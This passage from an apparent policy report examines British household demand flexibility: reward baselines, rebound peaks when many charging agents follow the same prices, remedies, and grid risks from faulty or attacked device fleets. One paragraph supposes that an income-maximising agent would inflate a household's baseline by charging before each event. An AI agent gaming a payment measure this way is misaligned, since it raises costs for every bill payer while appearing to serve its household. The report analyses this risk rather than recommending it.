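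A company can make it hard for a household to switch providers even if it has no contract with that household. Several respondents warned DESNZ that load controllers could become "technical gatekeepers" because they control how a device pairs, communicates or registers for a market. The risk is greatest when the load controller also makes the device. Eight of 25 respondents wanted load controllers to have their own duty not to obstruct switching, while 13 did not. DESNZ decided against such a duty for now and expects the company that signed up the customer to secure the load controller's cooperation by contract.

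Ofgem has at least clarified that customers should learn before they sign whether their appliance can work with more than one provider. This will help people who are choosing a service, but many will already have bought a charger by then. Printing the same information on the charger's box would let them see it before they buy.

### Rewards measured against an estimate

Britain's Demand Flexibility Service paid households for using less electricity than predicted, so each reward depended on the prediction. *The Impact of Demand Response on Energy Consumption and Economic Welfare* (Jacob, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the grid operator ran auctions for reductions in demand, in which suppliers such as Octopus took part. The supplier sold its customers' reductions and shared the payment with them.

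The prediction is called a baseline. It usually starts from the household's recent use at the same time of day, and some schemes then adjust it for use earlier on the day of the event, since a cold afternoon often means a cold evening. In a simple version:

baseline = usual use during the event + (use earlier that day − usual use at that time)

reward = price × (baseline − actual use)

Suppose a household usually uses 1 kWh between five and six in the evening and 0.5 kWh an hour in the early afternoon. If it cuts its evening use to 0.5 kWh and changes nothing else, it earns £1 at a reward of £2 per kWh. If it also runs the washing machine and charges the car in the early afternoon, raising its use then to 2.5 kWh an hour, its evening baseline rises to 3 kWh and it earns £5 for the same evening reduction.

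Some customers have worked this out. In *Octopus Saving Sessions*, a thread on the bank Monzo's forum, one customer explained which hours before an event affected the baseline. In a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, another reported earning £10.31 from one session between 17:00 and 18:00 after deliberately shifting household use to the period from 13:00 to 16:00. The meter showed about 0.11 kWh for the hour and the app reported a 98% saving, which implies a baseline of around 5 kWh. That is several times what most homes use in an hour, although a home with electric heating or an electric car could have had a high baseline anyway. When a member of the BuildHub forum described the trick, Nick Thomas (2022) replied, "Perverse incentives. All good fun." These posts show that some people knew how to use the trick, but not how common it was.

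An agent could inflate a household's baseline, the estimate of normal use against which its reductions are measured, far more reliably than a person moving the laundry. An optimiser that controls a car and a home battery and is set to maximise the household's income would start charging them in the afternoon before every event, even if nobody told it to cheat. The better the agent served its household, the more this would cost everyone else who pays for balancing the grid. An aggregator that controls the appliances and is paid against a baseline has the same incentive on a larger scale.

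A randomly chosen comparison group gives a better estimate. *Measuring Large-Scale Energy Demand Flexibility* (Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein, 2026) compared 2.6 million customers who were encouraged to join the service with 119,999 who were not. An aggregator could similarly leave a few hundred of its customers out of each event at random, and NESO could pay it for the difference in demand between the two groups. Charging cars in the afternoon would no longer raise the payment unless the company also raised demand in the comparison group, which an auditor could look for. This works for a company with thousands of customers, but a single household has no comparison group, so its reward would need to come from a fixed payment or from a tariff in which it buys its expected electricity in advance.

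Even a well-designed trial can leave doubt about how households use electricity outside the event. NESO reports that the response in CrowdFlex was too small relative to ordinary demand to say confidently how much the rewards changed total consumption rather than shifting it between hours.

### Who keeps the savings

Drivers who joined the British managed-charging trial saved about £340 a year on average, according to Middleton. The saving is about £650 for a driver who switches from a standard flat tariff. Octopus estimates that its smart tariffs have saved customers almost £1 billion since 2017 (BusinessGreen, 2026).

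It is much harder to find out how much the companies kept. Metcalfe and colleagues describe the savings to consumers as substantial and say the tariff showed "potential to lower producer costs", but their abstract gives no figure for this. Without one, nobody outside the industry can tell whether £340 is most of the value of a car's flexibility or only a small part. Competition should raise the household's share over time, provided customers can move their devices between companies.

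Research on rewards can also help companies find out how little they need to pay. Simpson and colleagues set out to measure how much money it takes to persuade households to give up control of their charging. In CrowdFlex, higher payments produced a larger response, but lower payments bought more flexibility per pound. NESO also found that offering free electricity worked about as well as cash at roughly a third of the cost. Participants enjoyed it more than the other rewards, but it was also the most likely to make them lose interest. Paying households less for their flexibility helps other bill payers if the aggregator passes on the saving, but not if it keeps the money.

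DESNZ estimates that a home with a heat pump could save more than £250 a year on a smart tariff, but this assumes the heat pump doesn't run at all during peak hours and uses prices from July 2023 to July 2024. A well-insulated house might manage without the heat pump during those hours on a winter evening, but a draughty one probably couldn't.

### Homes that cannot take part

The largest direct savings go to households with expensive equipment. The Centre for Sustainable Energy, a British charity, studied areas where the network company National Grid DSO buys flexibility to relieve its local wires. National Grid DSO's *Making flexibility more accessible* reports that the households providing this flexibility were concentrated in richer areas where most people own their homes. Regulatory Assistance Project's *Flex-ability for all* says that lower-income households in Europe could benefit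 most from lower bills but are rarely the first to get the technology.

Households can also miss out for reasons other than income. Energy Systems Catapult's *Inclusive Smart Solutions* (2025) identifies seven characteristics of households at risk, which relate to matters such as tenure, health and disability, metering and housing type. For example, a tenant in a flat may be able to afford a home charger but have nowhere to install it.

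People without such equipment are often willing to take part. Nesta, a British innovation charity, cites research on the Demand Flexibility Service in which prepayment customers reported slightly higher rewards and satisfaction than other customers. Prepayment customers are more likely to rent or have low incomes. EV Fleet World reports that in a trial of price cuts at public car chargers, the response was stronger on average in lower-income areas.

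CrowdFlex used surveys as well as meter readings to study fairness. The Centre for Sustainable Energy analysed the answers separately for households that might be vulnerable, those that faced barriers to shifting demand, and those with equipment or circumstances that made it easier. In the summer 2025 survey, NESO found that 69% of all respondents were positive about the trial. The most common difficulty was remembering to take part. Automation would solve this for households that can afford it.

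The Centre for Sustainable Energy concluded that flexibility can be inclusive with the right support and protections. High participation alone would not prove this, because a household that gives up its evening routine for a few pounds may count as an enthusiastic participant yet feel the effort was not worth it.

Homes that can't shift their electricity use may still gain if flexibility makes the whole system cheaper. An early estimate for CrowdFlex put the benefits at £472 million a year after ten years. If the whole sum were split equally among Britain's roughly 28 million households, each would get about £17 a year, a twentieth of what the average driver saved in the managed-charging trial. Homes that can't shift their use also help to pay for the rewards, including any calculated from inflated baselines.

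Changing prices for everyone could bring larger savings but also more risk. In *Flex appeal*, Leather and Marshall (2025) estimate that varying prices by time and place could cut bills by around £200 per household, but warn that vulnerable households could face volatile prices and regional differences. In *A flexible future*, Citizens Advice asks the government for a clear plan to help people who face barriers, with better information, suitable regulation and products that are easier to use. Cheaper hours at public chargers would be a good first step, because drivers could benefit without owning a driveway or giving a company control of anything in their home.

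## Do agents that follow the same signal create new peaks?

An agent can serve its own household well and still help overload the transformer that supplies the street. Agents that receive the same prices choose the same cheapest hour, so cars that used to start charging at scattered times in the evening all start together at night. This creates a rebound peak, a new peak at a time when demand used to be low. Its size depends on how many cars share the transformer and whether the price rises as they charge.

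### Forty cars on one transformer

Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can carry 200 kW. Forty of them have the commuter's car, which needs 15 kWh by morning from a 7.4 kW charger, and everything else in the 100 homes draws 50 kW at night. If all 40 agents start charging at the beginning of the cheapest hour, the transformer carries:

40 × 7.4 kW + 50 kW = 346 kW

The cars need 600 kWh in total. Spreading the charging evenly over eight hours draws 75 kW and brings the total load on the transformer to only 125 kW. Both plans have every car ready on time, but the even spread leaves more than a third of the transformer's capacity free, while the other plan overloads it by 73%.

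Better software makes this worse, because language models that come within 0.01% of the cheapest schedule will nearly all pick the same hours.

In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German network with 99 homes and small businesses on a 250 kVA transformer, which can carry roughly 250 kW. In their main case, 30% of the properties had an electric car with an 11 kW charger and 30% had an 8 kW heat pump. The table shows the results for a winter week.

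| How the cars and heat pumps run | Highest load, as a share of the transformer's rating | Hours of overload in the week |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38% | 0 |
| Cars start at 18:00 | 138% | 4.25 |
| Cars start at random times around 18:00 | 79% | 0 |
| Each device follows the price | 253% | 7 |
| Central schedule for the lowest cost | 102% | 12.75 |
| Central schedule for the lowest peak | 38% | 0 |

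Random charging in the middle of the old evening peak strained the network much less than giving each device its own optimiser. The 253% is close to the physical maximum, because 30 chargers and 30 heat pumps draw 570 kW at full power. Voltage at the end of the longest cable also fell below the range that the European standard allows.

Each additional 30% of properties with a heat pump raised the peak by about 110 percentage points when the devices followed the price, but by only about 10 points when they ran as the house needed heat. This large effect comes partly from the set-up, in which the simulated heat pumps could refill their heat stores in about 20 minutes. Hein and colleagues chose this as a severe case. Giving the heat pumps different sizes and efficiencies lowered the peak by only 1–3%.

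### A ten-minute delay

The simplest remedy is to make each charger wait for a random time before it starts. If the 40 chargers each wait up to 30 minutes after midnight, the load climbs over half an hour instead of all at once, but the peak is still 346 kW. Each car charges for just over two hours, so all 40 are charging together from 00:30 until 02:02.

Spreading out the starting times lowers the peak only if the spread is longer than the time each car takes to charge. If the cars started at random over six hours, 13 or 14 would charge at once on average, and the transformer would carry about 150 kW. Sometimes more would charge at once by chance, but even 18 cars would bring the load to only 183 kW. However, many cars would miss the cheapest hours.

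In Britain, the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new private chargers to apply a random delay of up to 10 minutes by default. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow remote changes to the maximum.

Neither delay helps our transformer much. The rule makes more sense for the national grid, where the speed of a change matters as well as its size. When demand jumps, the grid's frequency falls until power stations or batteries raise their output. Suppose 100,000 drivers have set their chargers to start when a cheap rate begins at 00:30. Without a delay, demand rises by 740 MW almost instantly, about as much as a large power-station unit produces. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, demand rises by 74 MW a minute, and with up to 30 minutes by about 25 MW a minute, which power stations can follow much more easily. If a million drivers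 did the same, demand would rise by 740 MW a minute even with the ten-minute delay, so it is useful that the maximum delay can be changed.

Demand drops suddenly when the cheap period ends, because every car still charging stops. Home batteries can make both this drop and the jump at the start of the period larger. A 4 kW battery that sells power until an expensive period ends, and then immediately starts to charge, changes the household's demand by 8 kW. A half-hourly tariff changes the price every 30 minutes, but most of the changes are too small to affect when many appliances run.

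Chargers that provide demand response seem to be exempt from the delay, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide from the British charger manufacturer myenergi. The exemption is reasonable where a company has promised the grid operator a fast response, but it means the largest coordinated fleets may have no built-in delay. The company then has to stagger its own commands, and condition 10 of Britain's load control licence is the main rule that would require it to do so.

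### When charging raises the price

Almost every published simulation of cars that follow prices produces a new peak. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 38 of these simulations and found that 34 hold the wholesale price fixed, however many cars respond to it. That assumption is harmless for one car, which is too small to affect the price. But millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would push up the price in that hour until other hours were just as cheap.

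Take two one-hour slots, in which electricity costs 10p and 12p per kWh before any cars charge. Each extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by 1p. The cars need 6 GWh in total, equivalent to about 810,000 home chargers running for an hour. If they all charge in the first slot, its price rises to 16p while the second stays at 12p, and many owners wish they had waited. Nobody can save by moving once the two prices are equal. If *x* is the number of gigawatt-hours in the first slot:

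10 + *x* = 12 + (6 − *x*), so *x* = 4

The cars take 4 GWh in the first slot and 2 GWh in the second, and both prices reach 14p.

The feedback spreads the charging unevenly. If 40 cars on our street each needed an hour's charge and split in the same proportions, 27 would run in the first slot and the transformer would carry 250 kW, which is well below 346 kW but still an overload. With a small fleet, the feedback doesn't spread the charging at all. If the national fleet needed only 2 GWh, all of it would go into the first slot, because that would raise the price there only to 12p.

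Hirth modeled this mechanism in 100 German houses on one local network, using prices and weather from 2025. Half the houses had a car that charged at up to 11 kW by the hourly wholesale price and could also feed power back. Another 20 had cars that charged without regard to price. Hirth assumed 190,000 identical networks across Germany, for a total of 9.5 million price-following cars. He measured the local peak as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours in the year, adjusted for the cars' 18% increase in electricity consumption.

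The peak in power imported from the grid rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% when prices responded to the charging. The peak in power sent from homes to the grid rose by 115% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones. With fixed prices, the import peak passed its old level once 5–10% of households had a price-following car, compared with about 35% with responsive prices.

The 5% figure is adjusted for consumption, which is a fair way to test whether price-following cars strain the network more than their share of electricity use would suggest. But a transformer has to carry the whole load, and without the adjustment the peak rises by about a quarter, from 143 kW to roughly 177 kW. With fixed prices it reaches about 607 kW, which is what 50 cars charging at 11 kW would draw together on top of ordinary night-time use. Hirth remarks that 5% is usually well within networks' margins.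 Many networks could manage a rise of a quarter, but they would need more spare capacity than the 5% suggests.

Hirth also modelled home batteries in *The overlooked price feedback*. When half of the households owned a battery, the local peak rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive prices. None of the 18 earlier battery simulations in that review included price feedback.

The four earlier car simulations that did include it also found smaller peaks than studies with fixed prices, but the peaks did not always disappear. Hirth reports that in one, by Verzijlbergh and colleagues, cars that minimised charging costs raised the peak on a Dutch cable by 47% when the country had plenty of wind power, while uncontrolled charging raised it by 35%. With little wind, there was no new peak. Lilienkamp and colleagues found that, even with responsive prices, up to 7.8 GW of charging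 in Germany would have to move to keep transformers within their limits in 2030.

Wind matters because it makes the price less sensitive to extra demand. In Hirth's model, the wholesale price rises with the cube of the demand left over after wind and solar. When that demand is 40 GW, an extra gigawatt adds about 0.9 cents per kWh, but at 20 GW it adds only about 0.2 cents. On a windy night, many more cars can therefore charge in the cheapest hour before its price rises to that of the next cheapest. In a 2035 scenario with far more wind and solar, the increase was 43% instead of 5%.

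### If suppliers guess wrong

Real-time household prices usually come from the day-ahead market, so charging tonight can't change the price the agent has already read. The feedback in this argument therefore works only if suppliers predict how their customers will respond and buy accordingly.

Suppliers have a reason to anticipate the response, since wrong forecasts cost them money in the balancing market. Traders could also notice the pattern and profit by buying ahead. But the model assumes that suppliers anticipate the response correctly, while Hirth says anecdotal evidence suggests that today's suppliers do not anticipate it.

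Even a supplier that predicts well has trouble when the agents are too similar. In the two-slot example, both prices settle at 14p, and equal prices give the agents no reason to put 4 GWh of charging in one slot and 2 GWh in the other. Suppose the published prices are 13.9p and 14p. Every agent picks the first slot, and suppliers that bought 4 GWh for it need 6. If they expect the same thing the next day, they buy all 6 GWh for the first slot. Its price rises to 16p, the second falls to 12p, and every agent moves to the second. The fleet could keep switching between the slots night after night.

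Real cars have different batteries, deadlines and habits, which dampens the swings. A company that controls the cars can avoid the swings by putting two-thirds of the charging in one slot and the rest in the other. The feedback does support real-time prices, as Hirth argues, but it works more reliably when a company schedules the cars than when thousands of household agents respond separately to a published price.

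The feedback is also much slower on a time-of-use tariff. If a supplier promises 7.5p between 23:30 and 05:30, the household pays 7.5p however many other cars are charging. The supplier may lose money and eventually change the hours, but until then many cars will keep charging in the same hours every night.

### Streets with more than their share

A national wholesale price responds to the number of cars in the whole country, not the number on one street. Hirth tested this by keeping cars in only a quarter of the local networks, with the same number in each of those networks as before. The increase rose from 5% to 78%. Without the adjustment for consumption, the local peak more than doubled. With cars in half of the networks, the increase was 42%.

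A formula from Hirth's battery study helps to explain why clusters matter so much. Suppose that national demand, after wind and solar, falls steadily to a low point in the night and then rises again at the same rate, *r* gigawatts per hour. Batteries fill this dip until demand, and therefore the price, is level. The filled area is a triangle whose height, *D*, is the most power that all the batteries draw at once. Its base is 2*D*/*r* hours, so the energy it contains is *E* = *D*²/*r*, which gives:

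*D* = √(*r* × *E*)

On the critical December night in the study, *r* is 3.9 GW per hour and the batteries take 76 GWh, so *D* is about 17 GW, or 91 kW for each of the 190,000 networks. Other demand at that hour is 68 kW per network, which brings the total to 159 kW, just below the old evening peak of 169 kW.

If only half of the networks have batteries, the national energy halves, but *D* falls only by a factor of √2, to about 12 GW. Half as many networks share it, so each one's batteries draw about 128 kW, and its total of 196 kW is well above the old peak. The street itself is the same as before, but fewer batteries elsewhere push up the night price, so its own batteries draw more power.

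Electric cars tend to cluster because people with driveways and higher incomes buy them first. A national average can therefore look reassuring even when some streets have problems.

### What happened in field trials

Field studies use the way people really charge, which simulations have to assume. Hirth's review includes six, and five found new peaks.

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) used charging data from 96 homes in Britain. The company ev.energy scheduled each car to charge during the cheap hours on the household's tariff, typically 23:30 to 05:30. Because the homes were in different places, the study fed their data into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes and varied how many homes had an electric car.

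With scheduled cars at 20% of homes, a distinct peak appeared around 01:00. At 20–30% it was about as high as the ordinary evening peak, and beyond 30% it was higher. At its largest, the night peak was 2.4 times the evening peak on a heavily loaded semi-urban network and four times the evening peak on the other networks. Whether the cars were near the transformer, far from it or scattered made almost no difference to these figures. A single company scheduled all the cars, so company control doesn't prevent a rebound peak if the company schedules each car separately and ignores the local network.

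*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports the Alberta trial, which randomly assigned 202 cars to three groups in July 2023 and followed them until December. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 22:00 and 06:00 or between 10:00 and 14:00. Another earned the same rate for all home charging but let software reschedule it. The third carried on as before. The researchers then grouped the cars in tens, as if each ten shared a transformer, and gave each imaginary transformer a limit between 12 and 24 kW that changed daily.

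The reward for off-peak charging cut overloads during the evening peak by about 70%, but off-peak overloads rose by 133%. The average maximum load on a transformer was 24% higher than in the group that carried on as before. With managed charging, it was 17% lower because the software staggered charging among the cars on each transformer.

In the off-peak group, overloads more than doubled only during off-peak hours, although Hirth's review describes this as the increase in total overloads. Adding the peak and off-peak estimates gives a rise of about 10% in the total. The time-of-use reward therefore mostly moved the overloads into the night and made them sharper. Bailey and colleagues note that transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, although frequent overloading shortens their lives.

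Drivers overrode managed charging in only 44 of 5,743 sessions. But 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left the trial, compared with nine of the 70 in the off-peak group. Nine of the 20 cars that left the managed group were Teslas that lost their connection after password errors, so it is unclear how many drivers left because they disliked managed charging.

Measurements from a Danish residential substation with many electric cars show a similar pattern (Brylle, Andersen and Madsen, 2026, *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*). Load on the transformer reached as much as 50% above its rated limit, and 76% of the overloads came between midnight and 06:00, when both the wholesale price and the network charge were lowest. Smart-meter data from Flanders also show winter peaks between 22:00 and 01:00 on cables that supply many fast home chargers. Home batteries can create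 new peaks too. In a British trial with 708 installations in low-income homes, listed in *The overlooked price feedback*, imports peaked at 02:00, about 40% above the old evening peak.

These results don't refute Hirth's model, because most of the trials used fixed cheap hours, where the feedback barely operates, and none had enough cars to move a national price. But they suggest that streets with many cars can develop rebound peaks years before the national fleet is large enough for its charging to spread out. In countries that keep fixed cheap hours, the charging may never spread out.

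### Ways to spread the load

Appeals to drivers probably won't solve the problem. In *Show Me the Money!*, a field experiment on charging times, car owners responded strongly to payments, but moral appeals had no detectable effect. The main alternatives are to change what drivers pay or to limit or schedule charging directly. The table applies five such remedies to the street with 40 cars, assuming that everyone takes part and each works as intended.

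| Remedy | What it needs to know | What the household gives up | Highest night load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered cheap hours | Which homes share a transformer | The choice of cheap hours | 124 kW |
| Charge on the home's own peak | That home's meter readings | Fast charging at no extra cost | 125 kW |
| Local prices | Each transformer's load and how agents will respond | Paying the same as the next street | 125 kW |
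| Limit of 4.2 kW per charger | The transformer's present load | Full speed while the limit applies | 218 kW |
| Central schedule | The transformer's capacity and every driver's needs | Control over the timing | 125 kW |

With **staggered cheap hours**, the supplier divides the homes into four groups of ten and starts their cheap periods two hours apart. Only ten cars charge at once, apart from a minute or two of overlap at each change. A South Australian simulation by Wu and colleagues, described in Hirth's review, covered a network with 56 transformers. When every home had an electric car and started charging it at 01:00, when the off-peak rate began, 34 transformers overloaded, compared with five on a flat tariff. Staggering the start times avoided the overloads.

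The groups have to be balanced on each transformer, which is difficult when several suppliers serve the same street. A household in the last group also has less time to spare before work, and may get no useful cheap hours if its driver leaves at five in the morning. Suppliers could let such drivers choose an early group, provided not everyone asks for it.

**Capacity charges** make a household pay for how fast it uses electricity as well as how much. *Playing with Peaks* (2025) distinguishes a charge on a customer's own highest use, whenever it occurs, from one on the customer's use when the whole group peaks. The own-peak version needs only the household's meter. Under it, an agent would charge the commuter's car at just under 2 kW for eight hours instead of 7.4 kW for two. But the household pays more for fast charging even when its street has plenty of spare capacity. The group-peak version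 charges only for use that adds to the shared peak, but the household has to guess when that peak will come.

These charges look very effective in simulations. In a Swedish simulation by Lundblad and colleagues, hourly prices raised the average local peak by 73% once all cars were electric, but adding a monthly charge on each home's peak limited the rise to 10%. The results were less encouraging in a Dutch randomised trial with 600 households. According to Hirth's summary, a charge on consumption above 5 kW between 17:00 and 02:00 shifted car charging to after 02:00, and the new overloads then outweighed the relief earlier in the evening. A version that applied all day had no effect on the combined load of groups of homes. The trial is better evidence about today's drivers, but the simulations may be a better guide to agents that calculate every charge.

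Network charges that vary on a fixed schedule have a similar weakness to the Dutch evening charge. Hein and colleagues simulated adding a German network fee, which is lower between midnight and 06:00, to the wholesale price. The week's highest load occurred during those hours in 99 of 104 simulated weeks, compared with 53 without the fee. The fee reduced the weekly peak by at most about 10%, and in nine weeks the peak was noticeably higher than without it.

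A smoother option is to raise the price of each extra kilowatt gradually. *A Linear Pricing Mechanism for Load Management in Day-Ahead Retail Energy Markets* (2025) proposes a charge that grows with the square of a home's load. Suppose a household needs 6 kWh over two hours priced at 10p and 12p per kWh, and pays an extra ½p times the square of its load in each hour. Each additional kilowatt costs 1p more than the one before, so the agent's cheapest plan is to take 4 kWh in the first hour and 2 kWh in the second. The split is the same as in the national example, but it no longer depends on other people's cars or on a supplier's forecast. The charge also prevents the sudden switch, because if the first hour becomes 0.1p cheaper, the agent moves only 0.05 kWh into it.

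**Local prices** would be higher only where a transformer is near capacity. Brylle and colleagues favour them because a network company can send a price to a million homes about as easily as to ten thousand, whereas individual contracts take work for each customer. In Hirth's review, the only field study without a new peak used a local price. At public chargers in Utrecht, a network charge with three levels, set by each transformer's load, cut the share of time that transformers were congested from 1.6% to 1.3%. The trial's operators limited how much charging was allowed at the low prices so that cars would not all start charging again at once.

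That cap is important because a local price published in advance can cause the same rush as a national one, on a smaller scale. In another Swedish simulation, prices that differed between substations lowered the district's peak but not the peaks at individual substations. The network company therefore has to update prices as agents respond, or predict the response well. It also has to measure the load on each transformer and explain to customers why the next street pays less. Bailey and colleagues doubt that households or regulators would accept such prices.

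**Limits** need less information, because the network operator only has to measure the overload. But Germany's section 14a guarantees each charger 4.2 kW, and 40 chargers at that rate still bring our transformer to 218 kW, 9% over its capacity. The limit reduces a dangerous overload to a mild one, and removing the rest would take a bigger transformer or another way to spread out the charging. Hirth thinks the price feedback weakens the case for limits except where electric cars are unusually common. Operators can't choose where people buy cars, so they would still need the power to impose limits.

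**Central scheduling** can get closest to the ideal, but the result depends on what the scheduler optimises. When Hein and colleagues minimised cost within the transformer's limit, the program scheduled load up to that limit in every cheap hour. The total went slightly over the limit because the program left out some of the electrical load. Minimising the peak instead removed the overloads, but that objective did not include saving on energy.

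The peak also depends on how many drivers join. Rapson and Shaffer (2025), in *Smooth Operator?*, regard getting drivers to participate as a barrier to managed charging. If half of our 40 drivers join and the scheduler keeps their cars out of the cheapest hours, the other 20 bring the transformer's load to 198 kW, just within its capacity. If only two join (5%, close to the best result in the Californian email experiment), the load reaches 331 kW.

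Several companies may also control cars on one street, and none of them knows what the others plan. Samende and colleagues propose that the network operator give each company a share of the local capacity and adjust it as conditions change. The operator would pay each company for demand within its share, with a bonus for spreading that demand out. It could withhold part of the payment if a company exceeded its share. Companies would earn most by staying between 40% and 70% of their share.

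On our street, 150 kW is left after the other night-time load. Two companies with 20 cars each could have 75 kW apiece. A company that spread its charging over eight hours would use 37.5 kW, half its share, without knowing anything about its competitor's customers. Samende and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works in real time. The operator would also have to set aside some of the 150 kW for drivers who use neither company and have timers set for midnight.

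## What happens when control of many homes fails or is attacked?

Rebound peaks form while every agent works as intended, so network companies can learn to expect them. A fault or an attack can switch the same cars and heat pumps on or off at an unexpected time. The harm depends mainly on how many homes receive the wrong command, and can range from a few drivers without a charge to a national emergency.

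### How many chargers equal a power station

Ohme reports that its part of the CrowdFlex trials grew to as many as 20,000 customers, "flexing almost 150MW of electricity". That is roughly what 20,000 chargers of 7.4 kW draw at full power. Ordinary events moved far less power. The cut in the summer 2025 trial would be only about 1.6 MW if scaled to 20,000 Ohme customers. A wrong command could change demand by much more, because it could start charging every car that was waiting for a cheaper hour.

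Britain plans its grid to survive the sudden loss of one large source of power. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) takes 1,800 MW as the largest future loss. About 243,000 car chargers starting together would have the same effect. If only half of customers had a car ready to charge, it would take 486,000 customers. British suppliers together managed charging in just over 300,000 homes in 2025, so a fault at one company could hardly have had that large an effect. But the number of homes on special offers for electric cars had doubled in a year, so this may change.

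How fast the grid's frequency would fall from its normal 50 hertz (Hz) depends on the size of the jump in demand and on inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators. If *P* is the shortfall in megawatts and *E* the stored energy in megawatt-seconds:

fall in Hz per second = 50 × *P* / (2 × *E*)

NESO wants to keep the fall in frequency slower than 0.5 Hz per second, which requires 90,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia to remain after a loss of 1,800 MW. The lost power station would remove about 12,000 megawatt-seconds, so the grid needs 102,000 beforehand. The previous minimum was 120,000. Ofgem approved the change in May 2026, according to a later update to its consultation page, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). If 1,800 MW of chargers switched on together, the grid would lose no generator, so the frequency would fall slightly more slowly, at 0.44 Hz per second.

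Under this plan, NESO expects the frequency to fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years. At that level, automatic relays start to cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. This happened on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and unexpected failures at a wind farm and a gas power station. Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) reports that the power cut affected over one million customers. Home appliances didn't cause it, but software made the disruption worse. Some commuter trains shut down when the frequency fell, and drivers couldn't restart those with a recent software update, so passengers had to wait for technicians.

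NESO's estimate covers the loss of large units and of small generators that trip at the same time, but not a faulty command to thousands of homes. Ofgem asked Keith Bell, an engineer at the University of Strathclyde, to review the plan. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions and the Frequency Risk and Control*, Bell (2026) broadly agreed that the grid could run with less inertia without undue risk, but recommended steps to make sure the software that controls equipment on the grid is reliable and to manage its updates.

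### Updates, outages and misuse

A faulty update can make thousands of working devices fail in the same way. In December 2015, an update to Nest's internet-connected thermostats introduced a bug that drained their batteries, and in January 2016 some owners woke up in cold houses. Companies can limit the damage by sending an update to 1% of homes first. In a fleet of 20,000 chargers, a bad update would then reach 200, or about 1.5 MW of load. But the Nest bug took weeks to appear, so a trial of a day or two would probably have missed it.

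Wrong data can do similar damage without any change to the software. Examples include a mistaken negative price and the account error that dropped 725 OVO customers from CrowdFlex.

When a shared cloud service fails, devices can lose contact with the servers that control them. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted thousands of online services for much of the day. Owners of internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep couldn't change the temperature, and the company then added a backup control over Bluetooth. A heat pump that depends on a remote server has the same weakness, and losing control of it in winter would be more serious because the home could get cold.

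Deliberate misuse differs from both because an attacker can choose the moment. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 GW. The turbines kept generating because each had its own local controls, which suggests that how a device behaves without its connection matters as much as how secure the connection is.

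### Would the grid's protections hold?

*Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) describes early research on the misuse of high-power home devices. In simulations by Soltan and colleagues, sudden changes in demand destabilised the grid's frequency and made power lines fail one after another.

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) then modelled the grid's own protections in more detail, using a North American regional network with more than 5,000 connection points. In this model, misuse of home devices could split the network or force it to cut power to some customers, but the protections withstood a wide variety of attacks and prevented a complete blackout.

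That reassurance may be weaker for Britain today. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) points out that a grid with less inertia is more sensitive to sudden changes, and that batteries can feed power in as well as draw it. The relays that cut off districts also disconnect any solar panels there, removing supply along with demand. Bell questions whether Britain's relays, as currently set up, can still prevent a collapse, and wants the industry to review them during 2026.

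Grid operators can also run power stations in a way that leaves more room for a sudden change in demand, as *Mitigating Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids Using Cyber-Resilient Economic Dispatch* (2022) proposes. This protects against insecure devices already in people's homes. But it can require a more expensive mix of generation, and everyone who pays an electricity bill would share the extra cost.

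### Britain's two tiers

Load controllers had no statutory cyber security duties when the government published DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026) in June. Two sets of rules are coming, one for companies that control more than 300 MW, or about 40,500 home chargers, and one for those below that threshold. DESNZ chose the threshold with NESO because a compromised company of that size could affect a grid that was already vulnerable. A company's total counts every appliance at its maximum power, as in the proposed exemption for small companies.

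| | Under 300 MW | 300 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Condition 9 of the load control licence | Network and Information Systems Regulations |
| Duties begin | March 2028 | Around autumn 2027, if Parliament passes the bill |
| Deadline for the detailed standard | September 2029 | End of 2029 (proposed) |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which creates the upper tier, is nearly through Parliament. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. In June, DESNZ expected it to become law in spring 2027. Between eight and 22 companies would be in the upper tier in its first year, according to estimates based on market analysis from 2023.

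Both tiers require "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Ofgem will judge these against versions of the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. The framework describes results, such as detecting an intrusion or restoring a service, and each company chooses how to achieve them. According to CMS, the smaller companies will have to assess themselves every year and report significant incidents. The government's central estimate is that each large company will spend about £200,000 more a year on security.

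Companies under 300 MW will have 18 months from March 2028 to meet the detailed standard. Of the 20 organisations that answered DESNZ's question about this period, eight agreed, three disagreed and nine took no side. Some wanted 24 months, and many said they couldn't judge the timetable before seeing the final standard. DESNZ kept the 18 months but let Ofgem grant extensions. The largest companies would have until the end of 2029, slightly later than the small ones, although their general legal duties would start earlier. Both deadlines fall just before 2030, the year of Britain's flexibility target.

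### What the tiers leave out

Neither tier covers a manufacturer that only sends software updates, or a data platform that only publishes prices or weather forecasts, though these are two of the most likely sources of a fault that reaches many homes at once. Large load controllers will have to manage the risks from their suppliers, and the bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers, which provides some indirect protection. The draft appliance regulations also include security requirements for new devices.

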